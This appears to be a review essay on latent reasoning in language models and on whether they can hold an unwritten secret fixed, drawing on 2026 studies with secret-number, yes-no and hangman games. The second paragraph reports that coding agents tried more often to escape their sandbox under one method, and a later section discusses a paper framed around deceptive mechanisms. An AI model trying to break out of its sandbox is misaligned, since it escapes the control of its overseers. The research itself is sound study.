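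The controls help explain the large gains on Parents. DeepSeek got only 14.2% right with traces from unrelated problems in front, so the gain doesn't come from just having reasoning-like text in the prompt. It got 53.0% with no traces but with the question both before and after the document, which is more than it got with the traces after the document. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from having the question available while the model processes the document. If the target node is named before the document, the vector at each link can record whether that link points to it. On BFS, placing the question first barely helped (33.4% against 31.6%), presumably because the relevant nodes are identified only during the search.

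The method takes a lot of compute because it needs several full runs. The software can't reuse the document's cached keys and values from the first run, because the text in front of the document has changed. Zou and Tang also report that coding agents tried to break out of their sandbox more often when the method was used. They suspect that the method gives more weight to risky parts of the earlier reasoning.

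### Feeding back vectors

Some models return a result from a deep layer to the first layer without converting it to a token. Coconut, from 2024, processes the question and then feeds several vectors back into its own input before answering. A vector can hold far more information than a token. Training is difficult because nobody knows what the right vectors are. It has to run the steps one after another and trace the final error back through all of them.

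In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that generates thoughts in words and passes them on as vectors. The model reads the input in small chunks. After each chunk, a one-layer decoder takes vectors from near the top of the network and generates a short thought, which is often empty. A second module compresses the thought into vectors of a fixed size, and the model adds these to the next chunk near the bottom of the network. The thoughts never enter the context, so they don't lengthen it. Because the thoughts are in words, the training data can supply the correct ones in advance, which lets training process all the chunks in parallel.

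In one test, a small model was trained to track parity through at most 10 flips and then given sequences of up to 100. It was right 98.4% of the time. The same base model scored 54.7% when it answered directly and 12.4% when it wrote out its steps. Guessing would score 50%, so many of the runs with written steps may not have produced a usable answer. Writing makes it possible to track any number of changes, but the model still has to learn a procedure that works at any length.

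On school math problems, ordinary written reasoning still scored higher than the new method, 60.5% against 42.2%, but the new method was 2.7 times as fast. Coconut scored 32.7%, slightly below the score for answering directly.

The tokens still determine the vectors in these models, unless the software makes a random choice somewhere in the loop. The vectors give a model more room for intermediate results, but they don't by themselves let it vary its secret number from one game to the next.

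### A secret number between 1 and 10

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can keep an unwritten value fixed over several exchanges. They told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. After a standard reply confirming that the model had chosen one, they asked whether the number was $i$. They asked only one such question per game and ran 200 games for each $i$.

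If a player chooses the number $i$ with probability $p_i$ and answers honestly, the probability of a "yes" to question $i$ is also $p_i$. The player always has exactly one number, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes to } i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i = 1$$

A player who always chooses 7 says yes to 7 every time and never to any other number, while a player who chooses evenly says yes to each number a tenth of the time. For both players, the rates of yes answers across all the numbers add up to 1.

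The 17 models, all from 2024 or early 2025, gave these sums:

| Model | Sum of "yes" rates |
|---|---|
| 11 models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek V3 | Below 0.05 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |

Most of the models answered "no" to almost every guess. Any single guess is probably wrong, so "no" is the most likely answer each time, but a player who answers "no" to all ten numbers can't have one of them in mind.

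A sum near 1 doesn't prove that the model is holding a secret number either. GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 60.5% of games, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. The text before the question was the same in every game, so nothing could have made the model hold 7 in one game and 6 in another. The answers varied because the software drew them at random, even though the rates resemble those of a player who usually picks 7 and sometimes picks a neighbor. When Huang and colleagues changed the range, the sum for the same model was 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20, so its value near 1 for ten numbers looks like a coincidence.

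The standard reply also put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. They could have chosen a number in their reasoning before confirming the choice, but the experimenters had written the confirmation for them.

### Contradictions in longer games

In the yes-no game, the model has to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. Huang and colleagues used a list of 60 objects ranked by size, length, weight, density and hardness. A game ended in contradiction when no object on the list fitted all the answers. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and finished 27 of 200 games without a contradiction. GPT-4o mini lasted about 41 questions on average and never finished a game.

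They attribute the contradictions mainly to the lack of a stored object, but their own controls make this doubtful. When they named the object for the model at every step, it still contradicted itself in 158 of 200 games. When they also supplied the correct rankings, it did so in 145. In that condition, the model had nothing unwritten to remember and only had to compare two items on a list in its context.

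The game is so long that a constant risk of 0.5% per question would be enough to spoil 145 of 200 games. The corresponding rate in the original game is 0.8%. Storing an object might explain the difference between the two rates, but careless comparisons seem to account for most of the failures.

In a third task, based on a magic trick, the model is told to think of four numbers, rearrange and discard them as instructed, and finally name the last remaining number and one it set aside earlier. Following the instructions correctly guarantees that the two are equal. Most models that answered directly almost never gave matching numbers, while DeepSeek R1, which reasons in writing, did so in all 150 games. This doesn't show that R1 had held four numbers since the first turn, because it could have chosen them when the last question arrived and then worked through all the instructions. A model could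 also pass by giving the same number twice without following the instructions.

### Hangman with private notes

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) uses a better test of whether a secret stays fixed. The model hosts a game of hangman, and a simple program guesses letters. After four turns, the experimenters copy the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they ask the model for the secret word. In each of the others, they ask whether the secret is a particular word, either the one revealed in the first branch or another that also fits the board. The model passes if it answers yes to the revealed word and no to the rest.

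The table shows the percentage of games each model passed, from 50 games per entry.

| What the model could read | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public conversation | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| The same, plus the best of four existing memory systems | 6 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| The same, plus all its earlier reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| The same, plus private notes | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

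These are reasoning models, and in the first condition the experimenters deleted the reasoning after each turn, as many chat services do. A model could therefore choose a word in its reasoning and have no record of it on the next turn. The existing memory systems didn't help because they store only what the two sides have said, and the host hasn't said the secret word.

Baldelli and colleagues propose private notes as a remedy. After each reply, a separate step rewrites a short text containing the model's goals, facts and current observations, and the software inserts it into the next prompt. In one game, the notes recorded that the word was *planet*, that the player had guessed D, A and T, and that five lives remained. The notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the full reasoning. When the model itself decided whether to update them, it passed only 12% to 78%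 of games.

Another version of the test uses a training exercise for doctors in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. GPT-OSS 120B passed 96% of these games with notes and 26% without. Qwen3 32B passed only 18% with notes, and without them it often gave the illness away. A medical student practicing with a model that has no notes could get answers that fit no single illness and never find out.

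Baldelli and colleagues also ran one chat each with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025. The summary of Gemini's reasoning shows it choosing *GALAXY* in the first turn. When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the next summary gave the word as *JUNGLE*, and Gemini answered no. All three models later said that they had no stored word, though the question had invited that answer.

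In an example from Mozer and colleagues, a reasoning version of Gemini 3 chose the number 42, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. They say the number was still in the model's input, which would mean the model failed to use a number it had written down. But Baldelli and colleagues say chat services normally delete the reasoning, and if that happened here, the model no longer had access to the number.

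### What identical transcripts rule out

Baldelli and colleagues conclude that the failure is unavoidable for any model that sees only the public conversation. Gemini's two words illustrate their proof. Suppose the board shows six blanks and the player asks for an A. The host has to say yes if the word is *galaxy* and no if it is *jungle*. If the conversation has been the same in both cases, a model that sees only the conversation gives each answer with the same probability in both, so it can't be right in both.

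The argument is correct, but it doesn't fully support the claim that no such model can keep a secret that the transcript leaves undetermined and also stay consistent with that secret. A host that always plays *jungle* does both. It answers every question correctly for that word, and until the board is nearly full, the player can't tell *jungle* from other words that fit. The proof rules out only a host that has *galaxy* in one game and *jungle* in another when the two conversations are identical.

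*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the same limit with a game. A user tells a model to choose a number secretly and reply only DONE. The software always takes the most probable token until the user asks for the number, and only then draws at random. The model may say 7 in one game and 3 in the next, but it can't have chosen those numbers before the question, because its internal state was the same in both games until then. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice.

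Shkolnikov applies this to a study by Luo and colleagues, who stopped a guessing game at different turns and asked the model what its secret was. The answers changed from turn to turn, which they took to mean that the model's belief had changed. He objects that each answer shows only what the model favors after reading the question, which is itself new input. Similarly, a model that passes the hangman test might have chosen the word only when asked. Failing the test is more informative, because a model that had fixed a word earlier and used it in every branch would have passed.

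Huang and colleagues suggest testing whether recurrent models do better, because they keep a running state. Recurrent models may be better at following changes, but the tokens determine their state too, as with the parity machine, so the limit isn't specific to transformers. The hidden reasoning and the private notes get around the limit because the software draws their tokens at random and saves them.

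In ordinary conversations, a model might confirm its choice with *Got it!* in one game and *Okay, I have one* in another, and it could in principle associate a different number with each wording. Huang and colleagues removed this possibility by using a standard reply.

### A secret a transformer could keep

A transformer's architecture allows it to hold one secret that the text determines. Suppose that while processing the reply that confirms its choice, the network computes 7 and stores it in the vector at the last token. Later text can't change that vector, so when the user asks whether the number is 3, attention can retrieve the stored 7 and later layers can compare the two numbers. The "yes" rates would then add up to exactly 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar when it stores a rhyme at a line break and uses it several words later.

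Huang and colleagues describe the failure as a fundamental architectural gap. That is right if persistence means being able to choose a value freely, and differently each time, without leaving a written trace. But the architecture does allow an unwritten value to stay fixed, since cached vectors don't change for as long as the software keeps them. The models' failure to keep such a value fixed may instead come from their training.

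Ordinary text gives a model little reason to learn to hold a fixed, unwritten choice. When a person in a training document says she has thought of a number, the model can't infer which one. Committing to 7 would make its predictions worse whenever she had chosen something else. It predicts better by giving every possible number some probability and narrowing the possibilities as she answers. A model that predicted people's answers perfectly in this way would also produce "yes" rates that add up to 1 across the possible numbers, without having a number of its own. Chat training could reward a fixed choice, but only if it checks answers against each other across many turns or branches.

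At a low sampling temperature, where the software nearly always takes the most likely answer, GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 89.5% of games, to 6 in 8.5%, and to the other numbers almost never. This could mean that the model stores a 7 and checks each guess against it, or only that 7 seems like a number people would pick. Asking in separate branches whether the number is odd, or greater than 5, would help distinguish these explanations. A more direct test would replace the vectors at the confirming reply with ones from a game where the model had been told to use 4. If the model then said yes to 4 and no to 7, with every token unchanged, its answers would depend on a value stored before the question.
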